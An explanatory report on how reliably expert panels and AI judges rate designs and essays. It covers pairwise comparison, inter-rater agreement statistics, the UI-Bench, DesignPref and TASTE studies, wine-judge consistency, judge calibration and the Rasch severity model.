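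Differences in taste can make a panel's preferences circular. Suppose a third of the judges rank three checkout designs A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of strengths can reproduce this, so the model gives all three designs the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, when the preferred design in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. Hiring more judges from the same three groups won't correct this error.

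Organisers can check for this by comparing the model's predicted win rate for each pair with the actual one. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, a single ranking is the wrong summary, and it makes more sense to report results separately for different groups of judges, such as those who care most about speed and those who care most about appearance.

### A worked protocol: UI-Bench

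In UI-Bench, Jung and colleagues tested ten website builders, including Lovable, Replit, v0 and Figma Make. They had GPT-5 write 30 client briefs, six in each of five categories such as online shops and portfolios. Each brief was at least 150 words and set a goal, such as getting visitors to book or buy, but gave no instructions about layout.

Each tool had an hour per brief and up to two attempts, with up to two repairs per attempt for errors that stopped the page from displaying. The researchers kept the first usable result. This was a fair way to compare the tools' design ability, but the ranking shows little about how often they fail to produce anything usable.

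The judges saw two unlabelled sites side by side, in random left-right order, and had to view each whole page in full screen before voting. They had to choose one, with no option for a tie. Jung and colleagues asked about delivering to a client because they worried that "Which one do you like more?" would bring out personal taste instead of professional standards.

Each judge was asked for 60 votes over two sessions, but the 194 judges cast 4,075 in total, an average of 21 each. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs, or 1,350 across the 30 briefs, so each pair of sites received about three votes on average. That is far too few to say which of two particular sites is better, so the ranking depends on pooling results across briefs.

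For the pooling, Jung and colleagues used TrueSkill, a method related to Bradley–Terry that Microsoft researchers developed to rank video game players. It estimates each competitor's skill and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. Each tool's skill rating starts at 25 on every brief, rises after a win and falls after a loss, with larger changes when the result is surprising. A tool's final score is its average rating over the 30 briefs.

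Orchids came first with 30.1 (95% interval 26.6 to 33.6), followed by Figma Make with 27.5 (24.1 to 30.8) and Lovable with 27.1. Replit came last with 21.0 (17.6 to 24.3). Jung and colleagues describe Orchids as substantially ahead of the runner-up, but the two intervals overlap a lot, and the gap between the scores is about as large as its uncertainty. The evidence that Orchids is better than Replit is much stronger than the evidence that it is better than Figma Make. Figma Make was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only 500 characters, so it worked from shortened briefs.

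The paper doesn't report how often two judges agreed about the same pair of sites. A win rate of 57%, like Figma Make's, could mean that most judges mildly preferred its work or that some loved it and others didn't.

Many leaderboards let anyone vote, but Jung and colleagues preferred invited professionals, partly because they think trained designers are better placed to apply a professional standard and partly because voters on a public site can follow the crowd. Fixed briefs also keep the results from depending on how well voters write their own requests. These are good reasons for studying what a professional would deliver, but weaker ones for studying what shoppers like, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that expert taste matches lay taste only moderately.

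### Comparative judgement in schools

Jung and colleagues support comparison by citing school assessments with reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.97, which would be remarkably high for essays. In one of these, by Whitehouse and Pollitt, 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays and produced a ranking with a reliability of 0.97. Other researchers have since shown that figures like this can be too high.

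The statistic in question is scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between essays:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

Here SD² is the variance of the estimated scores and MSE is the average squared error in them. If the variance is 4 and the MSE is 0.4, the reliability is 0.9. Anything that artificially spreads out the scores will raise the reliability.

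Adaptive pairing saves judges' time by using early results to match essays that seem close in quality. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated the process and found that it could give a reliability above 0.8 from random data. This might happen because, if judges tossed coins, essays that won their first few tosses would mostly be paired with other winners, and losers with other losers. The two groups would then be compared too rarely to show that the gap between them was luck.

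The dispute has led many researchers to avoid adaptive pairing. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that the team behind the software also developed a modified algorithm in response to Bramley's criticism. No More Marking's *Reliability*, a guide for researchers, calls scale separation reliability "contentious" and recommends reporting it alongside the agreement between two independent groups of judges.

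Kinnear and colleagues give the best available estimate of how much adaptive pairing affects reported reliability. Among studies that used up to about 50 comparisons per item, the average scale separation reliability was 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without. They also calculated split-half reliability by randomly dividing the judges into two groups, scoring the items from each group's votes, and correlating the two sets of scores. Across all 101 datasets, the median was 0.79, compared with 0.91 for scale separation. The split-half figure is somewhat too low because each group supplies only half the votes, so the true reliability probably lies between the two. They suggest collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items and aiming for a scale separation reliability of at least 0.8.

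Comparative judgement therefore gives quite reliable rankings of school essays, though the highest figures overstate their reliability. Reliable rankings can still disagree with other evidence. Tes' *Weak link found between teacher assessments and comparative judgement results* reports on a project in which more than 1,300 teachers judged the writing of 6,200 pupils with a reliability of 0.91. In the 21 schools where a comparison was possible, the results were only weakly related to the teachers' own assessments from a few months before, and either set of results could be the misleading one.

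### Adding AI judges

No More Marking has since added AI judges to its panels, and the format of the question affected their reliability too. The company first asked language models to mark each piece of writing against a rubric. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* describes the results as underwhelming, with large and inexplicable errors even when the averages looked good. The models were much more reliable when asked which of two pieces was better. Absolute marking also went badly in a separate project on degree-level work. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* reports that AI marks fell in the right degree band only 35% to 63% of the time, and that the AI gave too much weight to length and vocabulary.

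In an early trial by No More Marking, the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment*. Human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time in the company's previous assessment of the same age group. In a later assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools, the AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 human decisions, according to No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*. Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* reports a rate of 77% in a trial with history essays. Guessing would give 50%. All these rates depend on how different the paired essays are, because both human and AI judges agree more often when one essay is clearly better.

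Half of the disagreements in the larger assessment were of 15 points or less on a scale from about 300 to 700, and only 324 exceeded 80 points. The company looked into the largest ones and attributed them to human judges pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. This explanation is plausible, though the company sells the system and so isn't neutral. Handwriting has no real equivalent in design, because a design panel is also judging appearance, so it can't expect the same benefit.

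The company recommends giving 90% of the judging to AI and 10% to teachers, which means teachers still see every piece twice. An exam board in England could not give AI all the judging. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* confirms that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark breaks the exam regulator's rules.

High agreement among AI judges does not by itself show that they judge well. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon find that the company's AI judges agree with each other more than humans do, but they point out that a judge who only measured length would also be perfectly consistent. They haven't found a way for pupils to trick the system into giving top marks, but they say that proper adversarial tests are still to come and that AI judges struggle with writing unlike anything in their training data.

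### Keeping votes blind and separate

Whatever the question, the organisers have to stop irrelevant information from influencing the answers, most obviously by hiding who made the work. A designer who knows that one checkout came from a famous AI company may look for reasons to admire or dislike it. Hiding the name may not be enough if a tool has a recognisable style. Jung and colleagues noticed that several tools reused the same generic blue buttons, which an experienced user might have recognised. The risk was probably small in their study, because 89% of the judges had never used an AI tool to build a site or app.

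Random left-right order keeps careless votes from favouring one design. Suppose judges choose the left-hand design without much thought in one comparison out of ten. If one of two equally good checkouts always appears on the left, it will win 55% of the votes. With random placement, each wins 50%. The careless votes still pull every real preference towards 50%. *Generation Navigator* (2026), a study of AI image generation, also randomised the order when it asked people to compare anonymised pictures, and it allowed ties.

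Judges should also vote without seeing how others have voted. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on a news site where readers could vote comments up or down. The researchers randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments. A comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely than an untouched one to get an up-vote from the next reader, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes had no such lasting effect because other readers tended to correct them.

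The strength of herding depends on the setting. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about IT, economics or general news. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* found no evidence of it among reviewers at ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, when the organisers influenced which reviewer opened the discussion. Those reviewers had already scored the papers, whereas a reader of online comments may see the current rating before forming an opinion.

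Discussion can still make a panel's answers look better than they are. In *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, people estimated the prices of paintings, talked in groups and estimated again. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident. A retailer that let its designers talk first might see five matching votes and think it had five independent opinions. It is safer to record each judge's vote privately and then hold the discussion, which can still bring out the reasons that a bare comparison leaves out.

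## How far expert judges agree, and what disagreement means

Even designers who vote privately and carefully will often disagree about which checkout is better. Before deciding how to respond, the retailer needs to know whether the designers agree more often than they would by chance, and whether their disagreements are mistakes or differences in taste.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can make the judges look more reliable than they are, because two people tossing coins would agree on about half of all either-or questions. With more than two judges, researchers usually average raw agreement over every pair.

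Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if the judges answered at random while giving each answer as often as they actually do. Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

For Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, 20 designers each compared the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. They picked the two positions about equally often, so chance agreement was 50%:

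κ = (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.248

Two designers would get this score if they both knew the same answer for about a quarter of the pairs and tossed coins for the rest.

Chance agreement is higher when one answer is very common. Suppose two designers each say that 90% of checkouts are fit to ship. They would agree on 82% by chance, both approving 81% and both rejecting 1%. If they agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or 0.17. That is lower than in DesignPref, although the raw agreement is much higher. Kappa can also be imprecise. In an example from MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, two raters deciding which comments were about appearance had a kappa of 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.99.

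Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In DesignPref these are 0.376 and 0.5, so alpha is also 0.248. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of judges, allows for judges who saw only some of the work, and can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

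How near misses are counted can change measured agreement a lot. Peng and colleagues' designers had four options because they also rated the winning screen "better" or "much better". They gave exactly the same answer only 38.6% of the time, and alpha fell to 0.104. But that calculation counts "better" against "much better" as a complete disagreement. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) gives an alpha of 0.265 when the order of the four answers is taken into account. The designers had very different ideas of what "much better" meant. One chose it for 0.17% of the pairs and another for 93.67%.

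### Agreement about interfaces

In DesignPref, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced four versions of each of 100 screens from written descriptions. Agreement between judges was highest for forms, at 72%, and was 66% to 68% for lists, phone diallers and search pages. For login screens, camera screens, media players and pages of legal terms, it was only 54% to 57%, little better than chance. The 100 descriptions covered 20 types of screen, so each figure comes from only about five of them.

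Much of a checkout consists of forms, which is encouraging for the retailer. The result for login screens is more surprising, since a login screen leaves a designer few choices. Perhaps the four versions were so similar that designers had little reason to prefer one. Designers also expressed strong preferences more often on the types of screen where they agreed more (a correlation of 0.77), which fits this explanation. Low agreement may therefore mean that two designs are about equally good, even if the judges are competent and share the same taste.

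The 2026 paper almost certainly uses the same data as the 2025 paper, although it describes its dataset as new. Both report 20 people, 600 pairs, an agreement of 0.624 and 1,378 written explanations, and their example screens match. The second paper therefore does not independently confirm the first. The 2025 paper describes the judges as professional designers with at least a year of experience, who took about 90 minutes, but the 2026 paper says that some were university students who had taken one introductory course in interface design, and that the comparisons took 2.5 to 4 hours. If the later description is right, DesignPref is weaker evidence about how far experienced professionals agree.

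Two other studies found somewhat higher agreement. In *AUV-BENCH*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 professional designers with at least three years of experience to rate 1,395 web pages. Three designers scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after studying 40 example pages that showed what each score meant. Seven of the 51 gave the same extreme score every time, and the researchers discarded their ratings. Among the rest, alpha ranged from 0.328 for colour to 0.431 for layout, with an average of 0.368.

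This result shows that shared examples and experienced judges don't remove most of the disagreement. It doesn't show that scoring produces more agreement than comparison, because Deng and colleagues' pages came from many websites, while the designers in DesignPref compared versions of the same screen. As with the school essays, larger differences in quality make agreement easier.

Judges disagree even when they can use the designs. Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026), in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, asked 17 people with a background in design which of two working websites was more usable. They spent an average of 55 seconds on each pair and clicked on the sites between four and five times. Alpha was 0.308 on the pairs that more than one person judged. Gao and colleagues had expected a low figure because the same AI model had built both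 sites from the same instructions.

They also had an AI model damage some sites, for example by making actions hard to undo. Three of the researchers then inspected a sample without knowing which were damaged. For 75% of the sites, all three found the damaged version less usable. The researchers knew what kinds of damage to expect, so an ordinary panel might do worse. Still, the contrast suggests that people with design training agree fairly well about serious faults and disagree mainly about close calls.

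### Evaluators who find different problems

Usability specialists have known about a related difficulty since the 1990s. When several of them list the problems in the same product, their lists overlap little. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (1998), Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch the same four recorded usability tests. Of the 93 problems the evaluators found in total, 20% appeared on all four lists and 46% on only one.

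Kappa doesn't suit lists like these because its calculation includes cases where both judges say no, and nobody can count the things in an interface that neither evaluator considered a problem. Researchers instead use "any-two agreement", the number of problems both evaluators report divided by the number that at least one reports. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, gives an example from the first of Rolf Molich's Comparative Usability Evaluations, in which independent teams assess the same product. Two of the four teams reported 100 different problems between them and had two in common, so their agreement was 2%. The average over all pairs of teams was about 4%, and only one of the 162 problems appeared on all four lists.

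Experts, like novices, disagree substantially about which usability problems an interface has. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies of three common evaluation methods: checking an interface against design principles, stepping through a task as a user would, and watching users who think aloud. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Evaluators disagreed about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

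Part of the disagreement comes from evaluators seeing different things. In Molich's studies, teams could usually choose their own methods, tasks and test users. Across 33 results that Sauro collected, the median any-two agreement was 27%, but it was 59% among the results where evaluators had watched exactly the same users. But even when nine experienced professionals watched the same moderated sessions in *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), each reported on average only a third of the problems that the nine found between them.

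These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 62.4% in DesignPref. An evaluator who leaves a problem off the list may have missed it, and might agree that it is a problem if a colleague pointed it out. The figures also depend on who decides whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. Sauro found only one study that explained its method for deciding this.

A retailer that wants a list of faults to fix is better off combining the evaluators' lists than taking a majority vote, which would discard every problem that only one evaluator noticed, including any real ones. When the retailer only wants to know which checkout is better, two designers with identical tastes may still vote differently because one noticed the hidden delivery charge and the other noticed the confusing address form.

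### The designers' TASTE dataset

The most detailed evidence on agreement about graphic design is the designers' TASTE dataset, which Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues released in May 2026. It covers posters, flyers, logos, presentations, social media posts and similar work by four image models: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. It is unrelated to Anthropic's TASTE benchmark of research proposals.

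Ten graphic designers, with 4 to 10 years of experience and paid about $90 an hour, judged the images in two groups of five. One group worked from briefs that described the style of the design and judged its overall appeal, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other worked from literal descriptions of what the design should contain and judged overall preference and whether the colours, the positions of elements and the text matched the description. Each of the nine criteria had its own set of 80 briefs.

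Each of the four models produced one image per brief, giving six possible pairs. The designers saw two images side by side, without the models' names, and had to choose one. The researchers then turned each designer's choices into a ranking of the four images.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

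Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings. If two designers put four of the six pairs in the same order, tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Raw agreement, the share of pairs they put in the same order, is (1 + tau)/2, or 67% here. The table gives the average tau, the raw agreement it implies, and a third measure that the next part explains.

| Group | Criterion | Average tau | Raw agreement | Briefs with a circular majority |
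|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Overall preference | 0.159 | 58% | 15.0% |
| Style | Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% | 12.5% |
| Style | Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% | 8.7% |
| Style | Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% | 13.8% |
| Style | Typography (quality) | 0.119 | 56% | 7.5% |
| Content | Overall preference | 0.163 | 58% | 15.0% |
| Content | Colour accuracy | 0.144 | 57% | 11.3% |
| Content | Position accuracy | 0.182 | 59% | 15.0% |
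| Content | Typography (accuracy) | 0.224 | 61% | 6.2% |

Professional designers judging AI-made graphics agreed more than chance would predict on every criterion, but only weakly. Zhu and colleagues ran the same calculation on other datasets and found that the designers agreed about as much as members of the public ranking types of sushi, who had an average tau of 0.144. Agreement was higher among people rating films (0.216) and people judging mostly photographic AI images (0.302).

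Designers agreed about twice as much on typography accuracy as on colour harmony. The accuracy criterion asked whether the requested words were present and correctly spelled, which is close to a question of fact. Agreement on typography quality was almost as low as on colour harmony, so the accuracy result doesn't show that designers agree about typography in general. Accuracy and colour harmony were also judged by different designers on different briefs, which may explain some of the gap.

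Experts can disagree widely even on a question that sounds factual. The designers also checked each image in the two overall-preference sets for hallucinations, meaning elements that didn't follow from the brief, and marked it as having none, a minor one or a major one. Alpha for these flags was only 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other. The share of images that a designer marked as having a major hallucination ranged from 3% to 26%. Most of the disagreement was over whether an image had a minor hallucination or none, so a more precise definition of a minor hallucination might improve agreement.

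### Random noise, rival camps or a weak shared order

Low agreement among the designers could mean that they chose at random, that they belong to camps with consistent but opposite tastes, or that they share a rough idea of which designs are better but vary a lot individually. Zhu and colleagues argue that their data fit the third explanation and exclude the other two.

The votes were compared with what five people choosing at random would produce, using three measures: tau, the size of the majority on each pair, and the number of circular majorities, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random rankings would produce at least one such circle in about 21% of briefs.

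The tau values and the majorities rule out random choice. Zhu and colleagues reason that camps of judges with rival tastes would raise the share of circles above 21%, while a shared order would lower it below 21%. The share was below 21% for all nine criteria, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them.

This reasoning works for three camps of similar size but not for two. Suppose three of the five designers like restrained layouts and the other two like busy ones. Whenever the camps differ, the restrained designs win three votes to two. The panel's ranking is then the larger camp's ranking, which contains no circles. So a panel split into two camps can still produce few circles.

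We also can't tell from the sizes of the majorities why the designers disagree. The table below gives the calculated sizes we would expect under different explanations. In the second row, all five designers share one order, but each departs from it on 30% of pairs. In the third, a group of three and a group of two have unrelated tastes, so the groups agree on half of the pairs, and each designer departs from their group's view 20% of the time.

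| Explanation | Five to nil | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| One shared order, with errors | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| Two camps, with errors | 18% | 33% | 49% |
| Actual votes | 17% | 36% | 47% |

The actual votes fall between the predictions for a shared order and for two camps. A better test is whether the same designers side with each other from one brief to the next. Zhu and colleagues measured how often each pair of designers agreed, and they report no sign of two blocs. In both groups, one designer stood out for disagreeing with the others on most criteria. This is some support for a weak shared order, but with five people in each group, it is limited evidence on whether camps exist among designers in general.

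### A ceiling that counts the judge's own vote

Researchers often judge AI models against the rate at which humans agree with each other. If a typical designer matches the panel's majority 74% of the time, a model that matches it 61% of the time has room to improve. Zhu and colleagues give 0.741 as the "single-rater ceiling" for their dataset, and describe it as how often one designer agrees with the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the number of votes for the winner by five, so each designer's own vote counts toward the majority it is compared with.

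The published vote splits are enough to correct this. Of all pairs, 17.3% were unanimous, 36.1% split four to one and 46.6% split three to two. The paper's calculation is:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741

Removing each designer's own vote makes no difference to unanimous pairs. It makes none to four-to-one pairs either, because the four still match the majority of the others and the dissenter still doesn't. The change comes in the three-to-two pairs. For each of the three designers on the winning side, the other four are tied at two votes each. For each of the two on the losing side, the others are three to one against. Counting a tie as half a match, the average for these pairs is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/5, or 0.3 instead of 0.6:

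0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.602

Coin tosses provide a useful check. Five people tossing coins would be unanimous on 6.25% of pairs, split four to one on 31.25% and split three to two on 62.5%. On the paper's measure they would score:

0.0625 × 1 + 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.6875

Random raters would score 0.5 with their own votes removed. The paper lists 0.5 as the score of a random rater next to its ceiling of 0.741, which makes the designers look 24 points better than chance. When both are scored the same way, the designers are about 10 points better.

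A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on their data matched the panel's majority on 61.1% of test pairs, which they conclude is about 13 points short of a single designer. Measured against the corrected figure, the model is roughly level with a single designer. This comparison isn't exact, because the model had to predict the majority of five designers and the corrected figure uses four. They also chose the best of several versions of the model on the same test pairs, which slightly inflates its score. None of the existing models they tested as judges reached 55%, so those models fall short of a designer on either figure.

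A model could score higher than any single designer at predicting the majority's judgment. This could happen if designers share an underlying ranking but often depart from it by mistake, and the model learns that ranking.

### Error or taste

If each pair in DesignPref had one right answer and every designer chose it 75% of the time, two designers would both be right on 0.75² of pairs and both be wrong on 0.25², so they would agree on 62.5%. This is almost exactly how often they did agree. On this reading, the designers are fairly good judges who make mistakes, and averaging more designers' judgments would bring the panel closer to the right answer.

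The designers may instead want different things, such as calm layouts or dense ones. In that case, a larger panel only measures the split more accurately. The result depends on who is on the panel, and averaging hides that a large minority would have preferred the other design.

The designers' explanations support this second reading. In a follow-up to DesignPref, 13 of the 20 designers explained their choices on the 106 most evenly split pairs. They often noticed the same feature but valued it differently. Some found a light theme trustworthy while others thought a dark one looked premium, and some liked large photographs that others found distracting. When they saw their earlier choices, they kept 92.7% of them. But showing people their previous answer encourages them to repeat it, so this is a weak test of whether preferences are stable.

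Each person also tended to give the same kinds of reasons for different choices. For the 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues repeatedly split the explanations in half and compared what each person emphasized in the two halves. The correlation was 0.92 for readability against visual polish and 0.84 for simplicity against completeness, but only 0.53 for light against dark themes. These figures show that people explain their choices consistently, but not that the stated reasons caused the choices.

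If judges really differ in taste, a model trained on one person's choices should predict that person's other choices better than a model trained on everyone's. In DesignPref, Peng and colleagues trained a separate model for each designer. These personal models correctly predicted 60.16% of the same designer's other choices, while a single model trained on all the designers' choices predicted 57.45%, despite having 20 times as much data. This suggests that averaging loses some information about individuals.

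The later paper makes the case look weaker. Its method predicts a new person's choice from how earlier participants voted on similar-looking pairs. Before the new person has made any choices, the method weights all earlier participants equally, and its predictions were right 61.12% of the time. After eight comparisons chosen to reveal whose taste the new person shares, accuracy rose only to 62.05%. Almost all of the method's success therefore came from shared preferences. But eight choices are very few, and more might reveal larger differences.

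Peng and colleagues also tested the method on 12 new users. Each user wrote a description of the interfaces they liked, and an AI model used it to generate 16 versions of each screen. The versions that the personalised method picked won 60% of their comparisons with those from three other approaches, including one in which an AI judge used the written description to choose from the same 16. But none of those approaches used the earlier participants' votes without personalising them, so the advantage might have come mostly from knowing what people in general like.

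The most direct way to separate error from taste is to show the same designers the same pairs again some weeks later, without reminding them what they chose. If they repeat only 65% of their choices, they agree with themselves hardly more than with each other, and most of the disagreement is error, but if they repeat 95%, most of it is a real difference between people. Neither DesignPref nor the designers' TASTE dataset includes such a test. Peng and colleagues mention that some people changed their minds when they saw the same or similar pairs again, and that some choices took seconds while others took much longer, so at least part of the disagreement probably comes from people being unsure of their own choices.

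The right response also depends on what the retailer can do with the answer. An app that generates a new screen for each customer can use differences in taste, by giving a dense layout to those who like one. A retailer that has to ship one checkout to everybody needs a single verdict whichever reading is correct, but it should still keep the individual votes and the reasons for them. If the two dissenters in a three-to-two vote both noticed a hidden delivery charge, the checkout needs fixing, but it doesn't if they simply prefer dark backgrounds.

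## What it takes for a judge to be calibrated

Some disagreements between designers are matters of taste. Others arise because one designer is stricter than another, overlooks a fault, or would vote differently next week, and organisers can reduce these by calibrating their judges. But people use "calibrated" to mean at least four things, and a judge can be calibrated in one sense and not in another.

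### Four meanings of "calibrated"

A judge may be as severe as the rest of the panel. If most of the retailer's designers would ship about 40 checkouts out of 100, a designer who would ship only 10 is more severe than the panel. A judge may be accurate, meaning right about work whose quality the organisers already know, such as a checkout they deliberately broke. A judge may be consistent, giving the same verdict when shown the same work again. A judge's confidence may also match their hit rate, so that about 80% of the verdicts they call "80% sure" are right.

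A judge who passes one of these tests may still fail the others. A designer who picks 40 checkouts out of 100 at random is as severe as the panel but neither accurate nor consistent. One who always votes for the larger photograph is perfectly consistent but wrong whenever that photograph pushes the delivery charge off the screen. The severe designer who ships only ten may still rank all 100 correctly. A designer who is right 60% of the time and claims to be 60% sure has well-calibrated confidence but is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. A colleague who is right 85% of the time and always claims to be certain is overconfident but far more useful.

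Organisers don't always need all four. Severity matters mainly when they are deciding whether to ship, and confidence matters if they want to give surer votes more weight or send doubtful cases to another judge.

### Wine judges who could not repeat their scores

Experience doesn't guarantee consistency. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports tests of between 65 and 70 wine judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four experts tasted a flight of 30 wines, which included three samples poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

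A follow-up, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009), proposed that judges should count as experts only if their repeated scores agree with a weighted kappa of at least 0.7. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges in either Hodgson's study or a similar one by Gawel and Godden would have qualified.

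Testing a judge with one repeated wine gives only weak evidence about that judge. Suppose a judge gives awards at random, with no award for 50% of the wines, bronze for 20%, silver for 20% and gold for 10%. That judge would still give three samples of one wine the same result about 14% of the time (0.5³ + 0.2³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³). *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* therefore develops a test that accounts for the chance of passing by luck. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many who failed had extensive professional experience.

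These figures may not apply to design, because tasting many wines in a row dulls the palate, whereas a designer can look at a screen again. But the figures are a good reason to test designers for consistency rather than infer it from their CVs.

### The calibration procedure

Calibration usually starts with screening. For the designers' TASTE dataset, Zhu and colleagues recruited through Contra, a network of 1.5 million creative professionals. Designers qualified by taking part in the company's earlier studies or passing its eligibility screener, and their profiles and client work had to show professional experience. Such experience is good evidence that someone can design, but judging other people's designs is a different skill. The retailer could test that skill directly by having each candidate judge a dozen checkouts before hiring.

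The judges then need anchor examples, which are pieces of work that show what each level on the scale means. The most useful anchors are borderline cases, such as a checkout design that only just deserves a 3 and another that just misses it, because most designers can recognise a terrible one without help.

Judges can apply the same written definitions with very different strictness. Zhu and colleagues told their designers to call a hallucination major if it was unrelated to the brief, and minor if it was related but differed from what the brief intended. The rates of major hallucinations that the designers reported still ranged from 3% to 26%. Zhu and colleagues attributed this range to differences in strictness, not disagreement over which images were serious failures.

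Differences in strictness are probably only part of the explanation. If designers who saw the same images differed only in strictness, a strict designer would flag every image that a lenient one called a major failure, plus some others, and subtracting each designer's severity would remove most of the disagreement. The low agreement on these flags suggests that the designers also disagreed about which images were at fault. Some of the range may also come from the images, because the two groups of five saw different ones.

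After studying the anchors, the judges do practice rounds. Each judge scores about ten checkout pages alone, and then the group discusses the largest differences in scores. A designer who gave a page a 5 may learn that it hides the delivery charge, or that everyone else reserves a 5 for work they would ship unchanged. The organisers discard the practice scores, and from then on the judges work separately.

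During the real judging, the organisers mix in reference items whose quality they already know. A short test of this kind is unfair to good judges. With ten items and a pass mark of eight, a judge who is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing. With 50 items and a pass mark of 35, only about 3% of such judges would fail, and someone tossing a coin would have less than a 1% chance of passing. But 50 items take a lot of paid time, so it makes sense to spread them over the whole job.

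The organisers also repeat some items without telling the judges, preferably days later. For comparisons, they should swap the left and right designs the second time. Otherwise a judge who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent. A judge who voted by coin toss would repeat at least eight out of ten votes about 5% of the time, so ten repeats can raise suspicion but not prove anything.

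Judges can pass all these tests in the first week and then start scoring differently. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of people's skill at working with AI, warns that severity can drift and needs monitoring. The simplest way to monitor it is to have judges rescore the same few anchors throughout the job. If a designer gives an anchor checkout a 3 in the first week and a 4 in the third, the designer has probably become more lenient, since the checkout hasn't changed.

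The remedy for a failing judge depends on how they fail. A designer who misses hidden charges can learn to look for them. A strict but consistent designer doesn't need retraining, because the organisers can correct the scores afterwards. If a designer can't repeat their own verdicts even after more practice, no correction will recover what they think, and the organisers should usually replace them.

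### Correcting for severity with the Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989, estimates how severe each judge is and allows for it. The version for a single criterion is:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = q − s − t_k

P_k is the probability that a design gets level k, and P_(k−1) is the probability that it gets the level below. q is the quality of the design, s is the judge's severity, and t_k is the difficulty of reaching level k. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a version for people and AI models who rate text summaries on several criteria. That version subtracts one more term, because high scores may be harder to get on some criteria than on others.

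Suppose a checkout has a quality of 1 and the difficulty of reaching a 4 is 0.5. For a strict designer with a severity of 0.8, the right-hand side is −0.3, so the chance of giving a 4 instead of a 3 is 43%. For a lenient designer with a severity of −0.8, the right-hand side is 1.3, so the chance is 79%.

Nobody knows the severities in advance, so a computer estimates them from the scores. For example, suppose there are only two levels, "ship" and "don't ship", and a strict and a lenient designer both judge the same 100 checkouts, all of about equal quality. The strict designer would ship 30 and the lenient one 70. If we set the threshold and the quality of these checkouts to zero, the strict designer's severity is −ln(0.3/0.7), or about 0.85, and the lenient designer's is about −0.85.

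The strict designer then judges the checkouts from tool A, and the lenient one judges those from tool B. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that checkouts from the same tool are equally good.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Strict | Lenient |
| Checkouts approved | 45% | 60% |
| Approval rate as log-odds | −0.20 | 0.41 |
| Judge's severity | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| Estimated quality (log-odds plus severity) | 0.65 | −0.44 |
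| Expected approval by a judge of average severity | 66% | 39% |

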